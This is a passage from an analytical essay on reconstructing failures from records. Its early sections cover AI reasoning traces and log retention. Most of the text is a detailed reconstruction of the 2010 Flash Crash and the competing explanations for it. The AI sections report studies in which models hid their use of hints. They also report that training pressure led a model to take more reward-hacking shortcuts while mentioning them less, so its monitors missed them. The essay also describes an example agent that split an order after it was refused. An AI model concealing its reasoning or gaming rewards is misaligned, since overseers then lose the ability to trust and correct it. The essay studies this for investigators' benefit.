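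But a trace may leave out what mattered. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) describes tests in which researchers slipped hints about the answer into questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet switched its answer to match a hint, it mentioned using the hint in its reasoning only about one time in four, Naru News reports.

This makes silence weak evidence. Suppose an investigator thinks it equally likely that a hint did or did not change an answer, and then finds no mention of it in the trace. If a model that used the hint stays silent three times in four, and one that did not use it always stays silent, the probability that the hint changed the answer is now

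$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.75}{0.5 \times 0.75 + 0.5 \times 1} \approx 0.43$$

So the lack of a mention in the trace has lowered the probability only from 50% to 43%. The one-in-four rate comes from an older model and an artificial test, and investigators should check it before applying it to a different agent. Still, an investigator of a case like EchoLeak could not rule out the malicious email as a cause merely because it is missing from the trace.

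Training can change how much a model discloses. To estimate what happens when training acts directly on a model's written reasoning, Google searched an existing training run for shortcuts, which are ways of scoring well without doing the task properly. Over the run, shortcut-related words became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions increased by 26%. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4% (figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report*, 2026, quoted in Cheng, *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, 2026).

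Anyone who judged this model by its reasoning would have thought the problem had shrunk by more than half, but it had grown by about a quarter. If the 26% increase reflects the number of shortcuts, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start, 11 of them unmentioned, there were 126 at the end, 46 of them unmentioned.

Google also looked at a comparable run after hiding the reasoning, and mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. Google took this as evidence that the direct pressure on the reasoning had caused the drop. The run was small and did not feed into any product, but OpenAI had found a similar pattern in 2025. When researchers penalised a model's reasoning about cheating, the model cheated less but did not stop, and it no longer wrote about cheating. Investigators therefore need a model's training history to judge what they can infer when a trace doesn't mention something, and a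 change log should note any training that rewarded or penalised the reasoning.

Some reasoning never becomes text. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki, 2026) reports that models that are better at predicting text before any further training also reason better without writing anything down, and that some architectural changes have the same effect. A TechCrunch story in Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) reports that OpenAI's Astra model uses one such change, "recurrent depth", which lets it work outside the usual step-by-step sequence. More generally, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) found that many of the properties that make agents monitorable are weakening.

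A business that deploys an agent may not have the full trace. In a thread on Google's forum, *Gemini Flash 2.5 Thought Summaries are often rude*, developers complain that they receive summaries instead of the raw reasoning, and one says the summaries are not much use for debugging. If the full text survives, the model's provider has it.

Investigators can treat a trace as a statement to check against other records, much as the regulators could treat the trading firms' explanations in 2010. If, according to the supplies agent's trace, the stock system requested 200 cartridges, the logged reply will show whether that is true. If the trace gives "for faster delivery" as the agent's reason for splitting the order, there may be no other record to check that against, but the refused order just before the split is a reason to doubt it.

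### How long to keep logs, and who keeps them

Ezell and colleagues want developers and deployers to store complete inputs and outputs by default, for the scaffolding as well as the model. An agent's scaffolding typically sends the model the whole history again at every step, so storing only what is new takes much less space than storing every input in full. If a run has 100 steps and each adds 2,000 tokens (roughly 8 kilobytes), storing the full inputs takes 2,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 100), or about 10 million tokens (40 megabytes). Storing only what is new takes 200,000 tokens (0.8 megabytes). However, some scaffolding shortens or summarises old history, and unless the smaller log also records those edits, nobody can reconstruct the model's exact inputs.

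Privacy is a harder problem than storage. A complete log may contain a user's emails, medical questions and passwords. The objection to the Consolidated Audit Trail, that a large store of sensitive data attracts thieves, also applies to these logs. Removing names only partly helps. Sidhu and colleagues note that researchers have shown that attackers can re-identify people in data that companies had tried to anonymise.

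Providers have mostly responded by limiting how long they keep records. Under the 2025 terms that Ezell and colleagues cite, Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years when it detected a violation of its usage policies. Ezell and colleagues similarly recommend keeping complete logs for an initial period and extending it if an incident needs more investigation. They would also allow longer storage from the start where the risk is higher, such as for agents that help with financial decisions or can make purchases from a user's account.

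An extension helps only if somebody notices the failure in time, and automated monitors miss many failures. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. If the office's accountant finds the surplus toner at the end of the year, a log made in early November and kept for 30 days will already be gone.

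Under some contracts, the provider has no stored records to keep for longer. OpenAI and Anthropic offered approved customers zero data retention, which means the provider does not store inputs and outputs by default unless the law requires it. Ezell and colleagues accept that this may make a fuller investigation impossible, but argue that strict eligibility rules could reduce some incidents, such as misuse. Such rules do less to prevent accidents. A careful hospital or bank is unlikely to misuse an agent, but its agent can still misread a document, and these customers have good reasons to ask for zero retention. They can keep their own logs, but if the provider sends them only a summary of the agent's reasoning, the full trace is lost.

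As a compromise, a company could keep some parts of the record longer than others. Timestamps, identifiers, versions, permissions and outcomes take up little space and reveal less than messages do, so the company could store them for years and delete the messages sooner. In the toner case, it would still have a record of the refused order and the split, but it would lose the stock system's reply of "200", which shows where the mistake began.

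Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's credit, to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Articles 19 and 26 require providers and deployers to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise, so a deployer could not rely on a provider's 30-day log. The Act specifies what logs must contain only for certain systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other bodily traits. For other high-risk systems, it describes what the logs should help with, such as spotting risks and monitoring the system in use, but doesn't specify which fields to record.

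An agent that writes code or orders toner would usually fall outside the high-risk category, so these duties would not apply to it. The Act originally set August 2026 as the start date for most high-risk systems, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying this until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and credit.

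## Rebuilding the sequence: the official account of 6 May 2010

The staff of the CFTC and the SEC turned their records into a timeline in their final report of September 2010. The timeline divides the Flash Crash into two collapses of liquidity, first in the E-mini and slightly later in individual shares and ETFs. Critics later challenged what the report implied about causes. All times are US Eastern.

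### A nervous market with fewer buyers

Share prices were already falling on the morning of 6 May because investors feared that Greece would not repay its debts. By 2:30 p.m. the VIX, an index of how much investors expect US share prices to swing over the next 30 days, had risen 22.5% since the market opened, according to the preliminary report by the CFTC and SEC. The price of gold had risen, and the euro had dropped sharply against the dollar and the yen.

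Buy orders waiting in the E-mini's order book also fell, from nearly $6 billion early in the morning to $2.65 billion by 2:30, according to the final report. Trading slowdowns became more common on the New York Stock Exchange. When a share's price moves too far too quickly, the exchange switches that share from automatic trading to a slower manual auction to give new orders time to arrive. The CFTC and SEC counted more than 200 securities with such a slowdown lasting over a second between 2:00 and 2:30, and about 1,000 in the next half hour.

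None of this made a crash inevitable, but a large sale would now push prices down further than it would have in the morning.

### 2:32 to 2:41: a large seller arrives

At 2:32 a mutual fund company started to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts. Each contract was worth $50 times the index, then around 1,100, so the order totaled about $4.1 billion. The regulators did not name the company, because US law generally forbids the CFTC to disclose such details. Reuters' *Single U.S. trade helped spark May's flash crash* used the exchange operator's internal documents to identify it as the money manager Waddell & Reed. *Last week's flash crash catalyzed by one firm* (Barr, 2010) reported that the company had already said in May that it was only hedging. It owned shares, and the futures it sold would gain value if share prices fell.

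Waddell & Reed used an execution algorithm set to sell 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, without regard to price or time. If 20,000 contracts changed hands in one minute, the algorithm would try to sell 1,800 in the next, whether the index stood at 1,110 or 1,060. A minimum price would have stopped the selling once the market had fallen far enough, and a minimum duration would have spread it out. The company had sold as many contracts in a day before, but that time it traded partly by hand and partly with algorithms that took account of price and time. It took more than five hours to sell the first 75,000 contracts that day, compared with about 20 minutes on 6 May.

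For the first few minutes, HFTs, arbitrageurs and longer-term investors bought what the algorithm sold, and HFTs accumulated about 3,300 contracts. The finance professor Varma (2010), in *Flash crash report is superficial and disappointing*, valued these at $180 million and objected that selling that many is not outlandish. But HFTs hold positions only briefly, so someone else would soon have to buy the contracts.

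### 2:41 to 2:45:33: the fall in the E-mini and the pause

At 2:41 the HFTs began to sell. Over the next four minutes they sold about 2,000 contracts, while the algorithm and other traders kept selling. The E-mini lost about 3% between 2:41 and the end of 2:44. Arbitrageurs bought the cheaper futures and sold shares at the same time, which drove the ETF SPY down by about 3% as well, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*.

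Few buyers then wanted to hold the E-mini more than briefly, and HFTs traded the same contracts back and forth among themselves, which the staff called "hot-potato" trading. In the 14 seconds from 2:45:13 to 2:45:27, HFTs traded over 27,000 contracts, about 49% of all volume, but bought only about 200 more than they sold. If firm A sells a contract to B, B sells it to C, and C sells it back to A, the exchange records a volume of three contracts, but nobody outside the group has taken on any of the risk. A program that measures demand by volume, as Waddell & Reed's effectively did, would treat this trading as a sign that the market could absorb more selling.

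By then the outstanding buy orders for the E-mini were worth about $58 million, less than 1% of the morning's level. In half a second at 2:45:27, several traders together sold 1,100 contracts and the price dropped 12.75 points, more than 1%, according to the CFTC and SEC. The E-mini reached its low of 1,056, and the spread, normally 0.25 points, widened to 6.5.

This set off an automatic safeguard at the exchange called Stop Logic, which pauses trading when the latest price would trigger a series of stop-loss orders that would push the price more than six points further. For five seconds from 2:45:28, the exchange accepted new orders but matched none of them. It would have waited another five seconds if too few buyers had arrived, but enough did, and trading resumed at 2:45:33 with 1,753 contracts at 1,056.75. By 2:53 the E-mini was at 1,118, slightly above its price of 1,113 at 2:40.

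Stop Logic had paused trading in the exchange's share-index futures 28 times since the start of 2007, including 18 times in 2008. The price recovered so soon after the pause on 6 May that many buyers had probably needed only a few seconds to respond. The timing alone does not prove this, since bargain hunters might have turned the price around without a pause.

By 2:45 the algorithm had sold about 35,000 contracts, at about 2,700 a minute. It sold the other 40,000 between then and about 2:51, at about 6,700 a minute, but the price still rose.

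### An illustration: a sale that chases its own volume

According to the final report, the algorithm sold faster as volume rose, even though the market had arguably not yet absorbed its earlier sales. Since some of the extra volume came from HFTs reselling what they had bought from the algorithm, it could in principle have been reacting to volume created by its own sales. Varma called this loop "pure speculation" and wanted the staff to demonstrate it, for example with a simulation.

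A simple model with invented numbers shows what such a loop would require. Suppose the algorithm sells *S* contracts in a given minute, other traders trade *B* contracts a minute for reasons of their own, and each contract the algorithm sells sets off *m* more trades as HFTs pass it on. Total volume in that minute is *B* + (1 + *m*)*S*, and the algorithm sells 9% of this in the next minute:

$$S_{\text{next}} = 0.09\,\bigl(B + (1+m)\,S\bigr)$$

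Sales are steady when the next minute's figure equals this minute's. Setting the two equal and solving gives

$$S = \frac{0.09\,B}{1 - 0.09\,(1+m)}$$

In the following table, *B* is 10,000 and the algorithm sells 900 contracts in its first minute. The last row goes beyond the point where a steady level exists.

| Further trades per contract sold (*m*) | Steady sales per minute | Sales in the fifth minute | Minute in which the 75,000th contract is sold |
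|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 989 | 989 | 76th |
| 5 | 1,957 | 1,867 | 40th |
| 10 | 90,000 | 4,411 | 13th |
| 15 | None | 10,619 | 8th |

Each contract sold in one minute adds 0.09(1 + *m*) contracts to the next minute's sales. When *m* is 5, this is 0.54, so each round of added sales is about half the size of the one before, and sales soon level off. When *m* is 10, it is 0.99, and the added sales hardly shrink from one minute to the next. When *m* is above about 10.1, the figure exceeds 1, and sales grow until the order runs out. But the danger starts well before that threshold. With *m* at 10, sales would in theory level off at nine times the volume of all the unrelated trading, yet the algorithm would sell its entire order in 13 minutes, before sales got near that level.

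In each row where volume reaches a steady level, the algorithm accounts for exactly 9% of it. A client might choose this target to avoid dominating the market, but it limits the speed of the sale only if the volume doesn't depend on the algorithm's own selling. A fixed maximum number of contracts per minute or a minimum price would break the feedback loop.

The model also shows why the staff's evidence leaves room for doubt. On 6 May the algorithm sold an average of 3,750 contracts a minute. Selling at that rate would require about 19,000 unrelated trades a minute with *m* at 5, or about 38,000 with no feedback. A very busy market would therefore have produced the same 20-minute sale without any loop, and the CFTC and SEC found that E-mini volume between 2:30 and 3:00 was about ten times the average for that time of day. To estimate *m*, an investigator would have to work out which of those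 trades would have taken place without the sale, but order logs don't record this.

### 2:45 to 3:00: the second crisis, in shares and ETFs

Many individual shares and ETFs were still collapsing while the E-mini recovered. The index turned upward at 2:45:28, but Varma notes that the worst damage to individual stocks came at 2:48 or 2:49.

The staff's explanation, based largely on interviews, starts with automatic pauses at trading firms. Many firms that normally keep buy and sell orders on the exchanges had programmed their systems to stop when prices moved beyond a set limit. This is a reasonable precaution for a single firm. If a share drops 8% in a few minutes, the firm's program cannot distinguish between bad news, a faulty data feed and a mistake in its own code, so it withdraws its orders so that a person can check. On 6 May many firms reached their limits at about the same time, and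 their buy orders disappeared. Some traders carried on by hand but could follow only a few of the thousands of securities that their programs usually covered.

Small investors' orders made the shortage worse. Brokers normally send most of these orders to internalisers, firms that fill customers' orders from their own holdings, rather than to an exchange. If someone sells 200 shares, an internaliser usually buys them at about the best public price. That afternoon many internalisers stopped buying and passed most or all of these orders on to the exchanges, adding sell orders just as the exchanges' usual buyers were leaving.

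In some securities all serious buy orders ran out, leaving only stub quotes, which nobody had meant to trade at. The CFTC and SEC traced this second by second in the shares of the consulting company Accenture. At 2:47:47 buyers were bidding about $30. Seven seconds later the highest bid was one cent. Some trades took place at one cent and others at more than $30 within the same second, because buyers still had to pay sellers' normal prices. The share price recovered within seconds.

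| Time of low | Security | Lowest price |
|---|---|---|
| 2:47:15 | Procter & Gamble | $39.37, or 36% below its 2:40 price |
| 2:47:28 | iShares Russell 1000 Growth (ETF) | $0.0001 |
| 2:47:54 | Accenture | $0.01 |
| 2:55:32 | Vanguard Total Stock Market (ETF) | $0.15 |
| 2:58:14 | iShares MSCI EAFE Growth (ETF) | $0.0001 |

The Vanguard fund holds shares from across the US market. More than two minutes after the E-mini had regained its 2:40 price, the fund traded at 15 cents, so its fall cannot have reflected what investors thought its holdings were worth.

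ETFs were affected most: exchanges cancelled trades in 227 of 838 ETFs but in only 99 of the roughly 7,000 other securities. In May, the staff gave one possible reason. ETF market makers limit their risk by trading the underlying shares or similar products, and they may have been unable to do so while those prices were volatile.

The exchanges cancelled 20,761 trades, nearly all of them at prices 60% or more away from the 2:40 price. The shares involved were worth $212 million at 2:40 prices, compared with the $56 billion traded between 2:40 and 3:00. About 86% of securities never fell as much as 10% below their 2:40 price. The 60% threshold was much higher than the 10% to 20% that exchanges typically used for an isolated error in one or a few securities. The staff counted 1,682 trades at between 50% and 60% below the 2:40 price, and sellers who had lost half their shares' value in these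 trades got nothing back.

Comparing exchanges gives a rough test of what made the damage worse. BATS, a newer exchange, handled 16.5% of trades during those 20 minutes but only 5.3% of the cancelled ones. The staff suggested this may be because BATS did not renew stub quotes once someone had traded against them. The New York Stock Exchange had no cancelled trades, probably because of its slowdowns. Both comparisons are imperfect because the exchanges also traded different mixes of securities.

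The records of who sold at these prices need similar care. Between 2:50 and 2:55, about 90% of trades against stub quotes were short sales, or sales of shares the seller did not own. Some of these may have come from customers selling their own shares rather than speculators betting on a fall. An internaliser that passes on a customer's order may first sell on the exchange in its own name and then buy the customer's shares to cover the sale. The exchange would record a short sale even though the customer made the decision to sell.

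### From six hypotheses in May to one leading seller in September

The CFTC and SEC's preliminary report of 18 May instead listed six working hypotheses and findings: links between index products and individual shares, a severe shortage of liquidity, conflicting rules at different exchanges, stub quotes, market and stop-loss orders, and the special exposure of ETFs. The agencies found no evidence of hacking, terrorism or a "fat finger" error, such as a trader typing a billion instead of a million, but could not completely rule these out.

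The staff had already begun to test some of these ideas. One was that shares fell further because the New York Stock Exchange slowed its trading and orders went to less liquid venues. But nearly 83% of the securities with cancelled trades did not trade on that exchange, so its slowdowns could not have affected them directly. Another possible cause was that Nasdaq and its sister exchange declared "self-help" against NYSE Arca at 2:37 and 2:38, just before prices plunged, and stopped sending it orders. But brokers and other exchanges could still send orders straight to Arca, and the staff knew of none that had stopped doing so before the market reached its low.

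The May report also described Waddell & Reed's sale, without naming the company. The staff wrote that one account entered only sell orders, was active from about 2:32 to 2:51 and averaged 9% of volume. Gensler had told Congress much the same a week before the report, as Financial Planning's *Waddell Mutual Fund Among First ‘Flash Crash’ Trades* reported. But the staff added that this trader and others had hedged on a similar scale before, and they attributed the trouble in the E-mini to "a confluence of economic events, market forces, and trading system functionality".

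By September the investigators had learned how the algorithm was set and how the high-frequency traders' holdings had changed minute by minute. They had also found only two single-day sales as large in the previous year, one of them by the same company. This is consistent with their May account, but it makes the sale look exceptional rather than routine.

The September account also replaced the list of hypotheses with a timeline. A list gives no event special standing, but a timeline has to start somewhere, and the first event tends to look like the cause. The account treats the nervous market as background and starts at 2:32 with the sale. It could have started earlier, with the firms whose buy orders disappeared from the E-mini's book during the morning.

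Other large sellers are easy to overlook in such an account. In May the CFTC and SEC had calculated that, between 2:30 and 2:45, the ten trading accounts with the largest net sales of E-minis sold 72,186 more contracts than they bought. Waddell & Reed's algorithm, by far the most conspicuous seller, had sold about 35,000 by 2:45, only about half of this total.

### "One big, bad trade"

Much of the press reduced the September report to a single cause. Consumerist's *SEC* (2010) said the crash was "Caused By Single $4.1B Sale", and The Economist's *What caused the flash crash* (2010) had the subtitle "One big, bad trade". A columnist wrote in WatersTechnology's *SEC-CFTC Find Flash-Crash Smoking Gun* that the world now knew "the face of evil behind the crash". Some outlets were more careful. Reuters wrote that the sale "helped trigger" the crash, and CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May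 'flash crash'* (2010) said the market was already under stress.

The staff concluded more narrowly that, in a market already under strain, a program executing one large sale "can trigger extreme price movements", and that the danger is greatest when the program ignores prices. This makes the sale a trigger and the state of the market a contributing factor. The conclusion does not imply that the same sale would have caused a crash on a calm day, or that the market would have been safe that afternoon without it.

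"Single trade" is also a misleading description of what Waddell & Reed did. The company placed one parent order, which its algorithm carried out through many small sales over about 20 minutes, and a person could in principle have stopped it at any point. The phrase covers only the first of the two crises. The sale may help explain why the E-mini fell 5%, but explaining a one-cent trade in Accenture also requires the paused programs, the internalisers' orders and the stub quotes.

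The newspapers' version had a basis in the report, where the staff put the sale at the start of their sequence and drew their first lesson from it. But Bart Chilton, one of the CFTC's commissioners, read the report differently. In *Crash Cart*, Chilton (2010) wrote on the day of the report's release that "there was no one culprit" and pointed to the news from Europe, the shortage of buyers and the links between markets as well as the sale. Waddell & Reed took a similar view. In a statement printed in aiCIO's *Flash Crash Report Points Finger at Wrong Source of Big Trade*, it agreed with observers who thought that the day's events "transcend the actions of any single market participant".

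## Testing whether the named trigger was the cause

The official report's timeline starts with Waddell & Reed's sale of 75,000 E-minis. Calling that sale a trigger means claiming that, without it, prices would not have collapsed when they did. Nobody could rerun the afternoon without the sale, so an exchange operator, a data firm and several groups of academics tested the claim indirectly. Some of them argued for other causes: reselling by HFTs, a breakdown of arbitrage between markets, or one-sided trading that had built up earlier in the day.

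### Was the sale large enough?

CME Group (2010), which operates the E-mini's exchange, defended the order the day after the report came out. It called the order a legitimate hedge by a manager with a $75 billion portfolio, and noted that 75,000 contracts were only 1.3% of the 5.7 million E-minis traded that day. The algorithm sold more than half of the 75,000 while the price was rising. In the three and a half minutes before the low, when the price fell fastest, the algorithm accounted for less than 5% of sales.

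These figures are compatible with the official timeline, but a share of trading volume is a poor measure of pressure on the price. Hot-potato trading among HFTs inflates volume, which shrinks every other seller's share. A better measure is the amount investors wanted to sell minus the amount they wanted to buy. Andrei Kirilenko, a former CFTC economist, and his co-authors Albert Kyle, Mehrdad Samadi and Tugkan Tuzun estimated this from the exchange's records in the 2017 version of *The Flash Crash*. They looked at accounts that ended the day with a large net position, which mostly belong to longer-term investors. Between 2:32 and the low, the sellers among them sold 33,944 more contracts than the buyers bought.

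Waddell & Reed's algorithm sold about 35,000 contracts in almost the same period. Without those sales, and with everyone else's trades unchanged, the gap would have disappeared. That makes a much stronger case for blaming the sale than the 1.3% figure does. But other traders would have acted differently in a calmer market, and removing a few of the other large sellers might also have closed the gap.

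The figure of less than 5% may partly reflect how the algorithm worked. It aimed for 9% of the previous minute's volume, so its share of current volume fell below 9% whenever trading sped up. If volume rises by 80% from one minute to the next, 9% of the earlier minute's volume is only 5% of the later minute's.

CME Group also wrote that the order adapted to the market's liquidity by following volume. But volume was a poor guide to liquidity on 6 May, as earlier testimony quoted in Benefits Canada's *Do We Really Need the Speed?* (2010) pointed out. CME Group also had an interest in the question, because it maintained in the same statement that its own markets had "functioned properly" all day.

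### Did the algorithm ignore prices and push them down?

Nanex, a market data firm, disputed the official report's description of the algorithm. In The Trade's *Mixed signals on 6 May*, Nanex's founder, Eric Hunsader, said the program "definitely takes price into consideration". If he was right, the sale looks much less unusual apart from its size. The article reported that Waddell & Reed was flying the algorithm's developer to its offices to settle the matter. The program's ownership was also unclear. Sources told aiCIO that it belonged to the broker, Barclays Capital, because Waddell & Reed was not a member of the exchange and could not trade there directly.

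The dispute over the algorithm's settings should have been easy to resolve. Vendors told The Trade that most systems of this kind could supply an audit trail showing which algorithm a client had used and with what settings. Outsiders argued about the settings because they had no access to such a record. The dispute also involved two separate questions, whether the program could react to prices and whether the user had switched that function off.

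Nanex also claimed that the algorithm never sent marketable orders. Marketable sell orders use up the waiting buy orders, which pushes the price down. If the algorithm's orders only waited in the order book, someone else must have sold into the falling market.

The finance academics Albert Menkveld and Bart Yueshen obtained data on the seller's own trades for a separate article, also called *The Flash Crash*. Kirilenko and colleagues quote Menkveld and Yueshen's finding that half of the sell orders were market orders and half were limit orders. At least half were therefore marketable, which contradicts Nanex's account. But aiCIO reported that Nanex had also received raw data from the trade, and the public cannot compare the two datasets.

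Even if Nanex had been right, Waddell & Reed could still have contributed to the fall. For example, if buyers arrive for 300 contracts at the lowest asking price and Waddell & Reed's order is first in the queue, they buy from it. The next seller can no longer sell to them and, if in a hurry, has to accept a lower price from another buyer. Waiting orders put less pressure on the price than marketable ones, but they still use up demand.

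Nanex suspected high-frequency traders. Financial Planning's *Data Firm Blames High-Frequency Traders for Flash Crash* reports that in October 2010 Nanex said Waddell & Reed's trades were "practically absent during the torrential sell-off". Nanex pointed instead to a sale of $125 million of E-minis at 2:42 p.m. and a sale of more than $100 million of ETFs just afterwards, which it believed were coordinated. The article gives the gap between the two sales as 25 microseconds when describing Nanex's claim, but 25 milliseconds when reporting the exchanges' reply.

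The unit matters because no signal can get from Chicago to New York in 25 microseconds. A gap that short would mean that someone had planned both sales or that a clock was wrong. A gap of 25 milliseconds would leave time for an ordinary arbitrage program to detect the first sale and respond. A new cable between the cities was about to offer a round trip of 16 milliseconds, or about 8 each way.

Nanex also accused traders of "quote stuffing", flooding an exchange with orders to slow down competitors. A Nasdaq executive said there was "zero evidence" of this, though many traders had withdrawn their quotes. The head of Tradebot, an HFT, said his firm had cut back its trading that day. All of them had a commercial stake in the answer. According to Melin's *Official Flash Crash Report Questioned In New Study*, a later Nanex study again found the seller more passive and HFTs more active than the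 official report had suggested.

In INSEAD Knowledge's *Warning Tremors Before a Flash Crash*, Yueshen describes the seller as a victim of the crash and estimates that selling at such low prices cost it between $98.6 million and $229.8 million, or roughly 2% to 6% of the order's value. That loss does not rule out the sale as a cause, since anyone who sells faster than buyers arrive drives down the price of whatever they have left to sell.

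### Did high-frequency traders behave differently?

The exchange's records for 3 to 6 May did not label any account as an HFT, so Kirilenko and his co-authors sorted the accounts by behaviour. They looked for intermediaries, traders who buy and sell all day but hold little. To qualify, an account had to meet three conditions over 3–5 May:

- it traded at least 10 contracts on one of the days;
- its net position at the end of the day averaged no more than 5% of its trading volume;
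- its holdings from minute to minute stayed close to that final position, with a typical deviation of at most 0.5% of volume.

An account that bought 52 contracts and sold 48 would meet the second condition, but one that bought 55 and sold 45 would not. The study classified the 16 most active intermediaries as High Frequency Traders and the rest as Market Makers, 179 of which traded on 6 May. It left 6 May out of the sorting because a firm that panicked and built up a large position that day would otherwise have dropped out of the group whose behaviour it was examining.

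The 16 HFT accounts handled 34% of volume on the three earlier days and 29% on 6 May. Over all four days, the two groups of intermediaries together never held more than 6,000 contracts in either direction. They bought as the price began to fall, but soon reached their usual limits. Other traders, probably arbitrageurs who were selling shares at the same time, bought most of the 33,944 contracts that longer-term investors wanted to sell. According to the 2014 version of the study, a reader shown the charts of HFTs' holdings without dates or prices could not tell which day was 6 May.

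The study then tested whether either group had responded to prices in an unusual way. For each second of trading, it related the change in a group's holdings to the price changes in that second and the 20 before it:

$$\Delta y_t = \alpha + \phi\,\Delta y_{t-1} + \delta\,y_{t-1} + \sum_{i=0}^{20} \beta_i\,\frac{\Delta p_{t-i}}{0.25} + \varepsilon_t$$

In this equation, *y* is the number of contracts the group holds, *p* is the price, and Δ means the change since the previous second. Dividing by 0.25 converts price changes into ticks, the smallest possible moves. The coefficient *β*₀ is the number of extra contracts the group buys in a second when the price rises by one tick, or sells when it falls by one. The terms in *φ* and *δ* account for the group's latest trades and its tendency to reduce its holdings. The term *α* is a constant, and *ε* is what the equation leaves unexplained.

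The study let every coefficient take a different value during the fall (2:32:00 to 2:45:28) and during the recovery (2:45:33 to 3:08:00). Adding its estimates together gives these values of *β*₀:

| Group | Rest of the four days | During the fall | During the recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| High Frequency Traders | 31 | 33 | −9 |
| Market Makers | −15 | −1 | −1 |

HFTs normally bought when the price rose and sold when it fell, and they did so to almost the same extent during the crash. Market Makers normally did the opposite, buying about 15 contracts in a second when the price dropped by one tick. During the crash they almost stopped doing this, and they tended to sell in the second after a drop. Kirilenko and colleagues conclude that Market Makers' trading pattern changed significantly and HFTs' did not.

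The result for HFTs is imprecise. The fall lasted only 808 seconds, and by the study's own margin of error, HFTs could have sold about 13 fewer contracts per tick than usual, or 15 more, without the test detecting a difference. The table shows that their response reversed during the recovery, so "unchanged" applies only to the fall. The HFT group is also narrower than what most people mean by the term, because the study classed very fast arbitrage firms with larger swings in their holdings as "Opportunistic Traders", whose share of volume rose from 31% to 40% on 6 May.

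### Why unchanged behaviour can still cause harm

A lorry driver who always brakes 50 metres before a junction will stop in time on dry tarmac but slide into the junction and crash on ice. Anyone who compared the driver's braking that day with earlier days would find no change, even though braking sooner would have prevented the crash.

On 6 May, the waiting buy orders in the E-mini's order book shrank from about 100,000 contracts in the morning to fewer than 1,050 at the low. An HFT selling 1,000 contracts to get back to its usual holdings would have used up about 1% of the buy orders in the morning and nearly all of them at the low. The study compared HFTs on 6 May with the same HFTs on other days. Measuring how much they contributed to the crash would require comparing what happened on 6 May with what would have happened if they had been absent or had sold more slowly.

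Market Makers changed their behaviour during the Flash Crash, but that doesn't mean they caused it. They may have lost money on the contracts they had already bought and become unwilling to buy more.

Kirilenko and colleagues also found one way HFTs' ordinary trading could speed up a fall. On 3–5 May, HFTs made 34% of the marketable sales at the best available price. Their share rose to 55% in the last 100 contracts before that price dropped, then fell to 15% in the first 100 after. They tended to take the last bids at the old price, so slower traders had to sell for less. The pattern on 6 May was similar but weaker, with shares of 26%, 39% and 15%. This costs slower traders little on a calm day, but it could matter a great deal when bids at one price after another are running out.

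The study also used only trade records, so it could not have detected HFTs withdrawing thousands of buy orders.

### How the conclusion about HFTs changed

The study went through several versions between 2010 and 2017. In an early draft, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues concluded that HFTs "did not trigger the Flash Crash" but that their response to the selling made prices more volatile. According to the 2014 version of *The Flash Crash*, HFTs "did not cause the Flash Crash, but contributed to it". Kirilenko used much the same words before a Senate committee that May, in *Testimony of Andrei Kirilenko* (2014). The 2017 version, published in the *Journal of Finance*, reports only that HFTs' trading pattern did not change when prices fell. It presents its basic comparison of holdings and prices "without making causal inferences", because each affects the other.

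The basic data stayed the same throughout, so the versions differ mostly in the inferences drawn from it. The draft has the clearest wording, denying that HFTs were the trigger but leaving room for them as a contributing factor. The 2014 wording says the same thing only if "cause" means "trigger". The 2014 version also recommended wider use of short trading pauses, whereas the 2017 conclusion makes no recommendations. The 2017 article does not claim that HFTs were harmless, so citing it as proof of that overstates its findings.

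### Did arbitrage break down first?

Menkveld and Yueshen asked why the seller found so few buyers. On an ordinary day, arbitrage lets someone selling E-minis reach buyers in other markets. Suppose that buyers in Chicago would take 1,000 contracts without the price falling much, and that buyers of SPY would take the equivalent of another 4,000. While arbitrage is working, the market can absorb a sale of 3,000 contracts. If arbitrage stops, the same sale is three times what the Chicago buyers would take.

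Menkveld's *Prices Vibrate Before They Crash* describes a method that uses price differences between venues to measure the strength of arbitrage, which nobody can observe directly. The method raised an alert whenever a standard statistical test showed that these differences were abnormally large. It flagged the E-mini and SPY, along with the 31 shares in the index that crashed most heavily, seconds before their prices collapsed. 3M's price on the exchange BATS drifted away from its price on other venues just before the drop. Yueshen writes in INSEAD Knowledge that when the gap between the E-mini and SPY was widest, a trader could have bought E-minis for over 1% less than buyers were offering for SPY.

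A gap of that size is hard to explain if arbitrageurs were still working normally, because it offered them an easy profit. But it doesn't show why they stopped. They may have withdrawn because prices were already moving too fast to trade safely, or because they no longer trusted their data feeds. In either case, the breakdown was an early symptom that then made the crash worse. The shares are also harder to interpret because a delay of a fraction of a second in one exchange's data looks like a difference in price. Menkveld and Yueshen call the evidence "suggestive" in their abstract, and Menkveld describes weakened arbitrage as a "potentially important contributing factor".

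Their account also has to fit the evidence that arbitrageurs bought most of what longer-term investors sold during the fall. Both can be true if arbitrage, the link between markets that the seller was relying on, worked for most of the 13 minutes but failed near the end, when it was most needed.

Ananth Madhavan's 2012 study examined a related weakness, the fragmentation of trading among many venues. As Kirilenko and colleagues summarise it, the study found that the ETFs that traded at stub-quote prices were those whose trading was relatively fragmented. This evidence has an advantage over any evidence about the E-mini, because there were hundreds of ETFs to compare on the same afternoon. But the more fragmented ETFs may have differed in other ways, such as how easily market makers could hedge them. Fragmentation also cannot directly explain the fall in the E-mini, which trades on a single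 venue, so it bears mainly on the second crisis, in shares and ETFs.

### Was there a warning? The dispute over VPIN

David Easley, Marcos López de Prado and Maureen O'Hara looked for the cause earlier in the day. They proposed that market makers lose money when they trade with people who know more than they do. This "toxic" order flow tends to be one-sided, because informed traders all want to sell or all want to buy. When the flow becomes toxic enough, market makers leave, and the next large seller finds no buyers.

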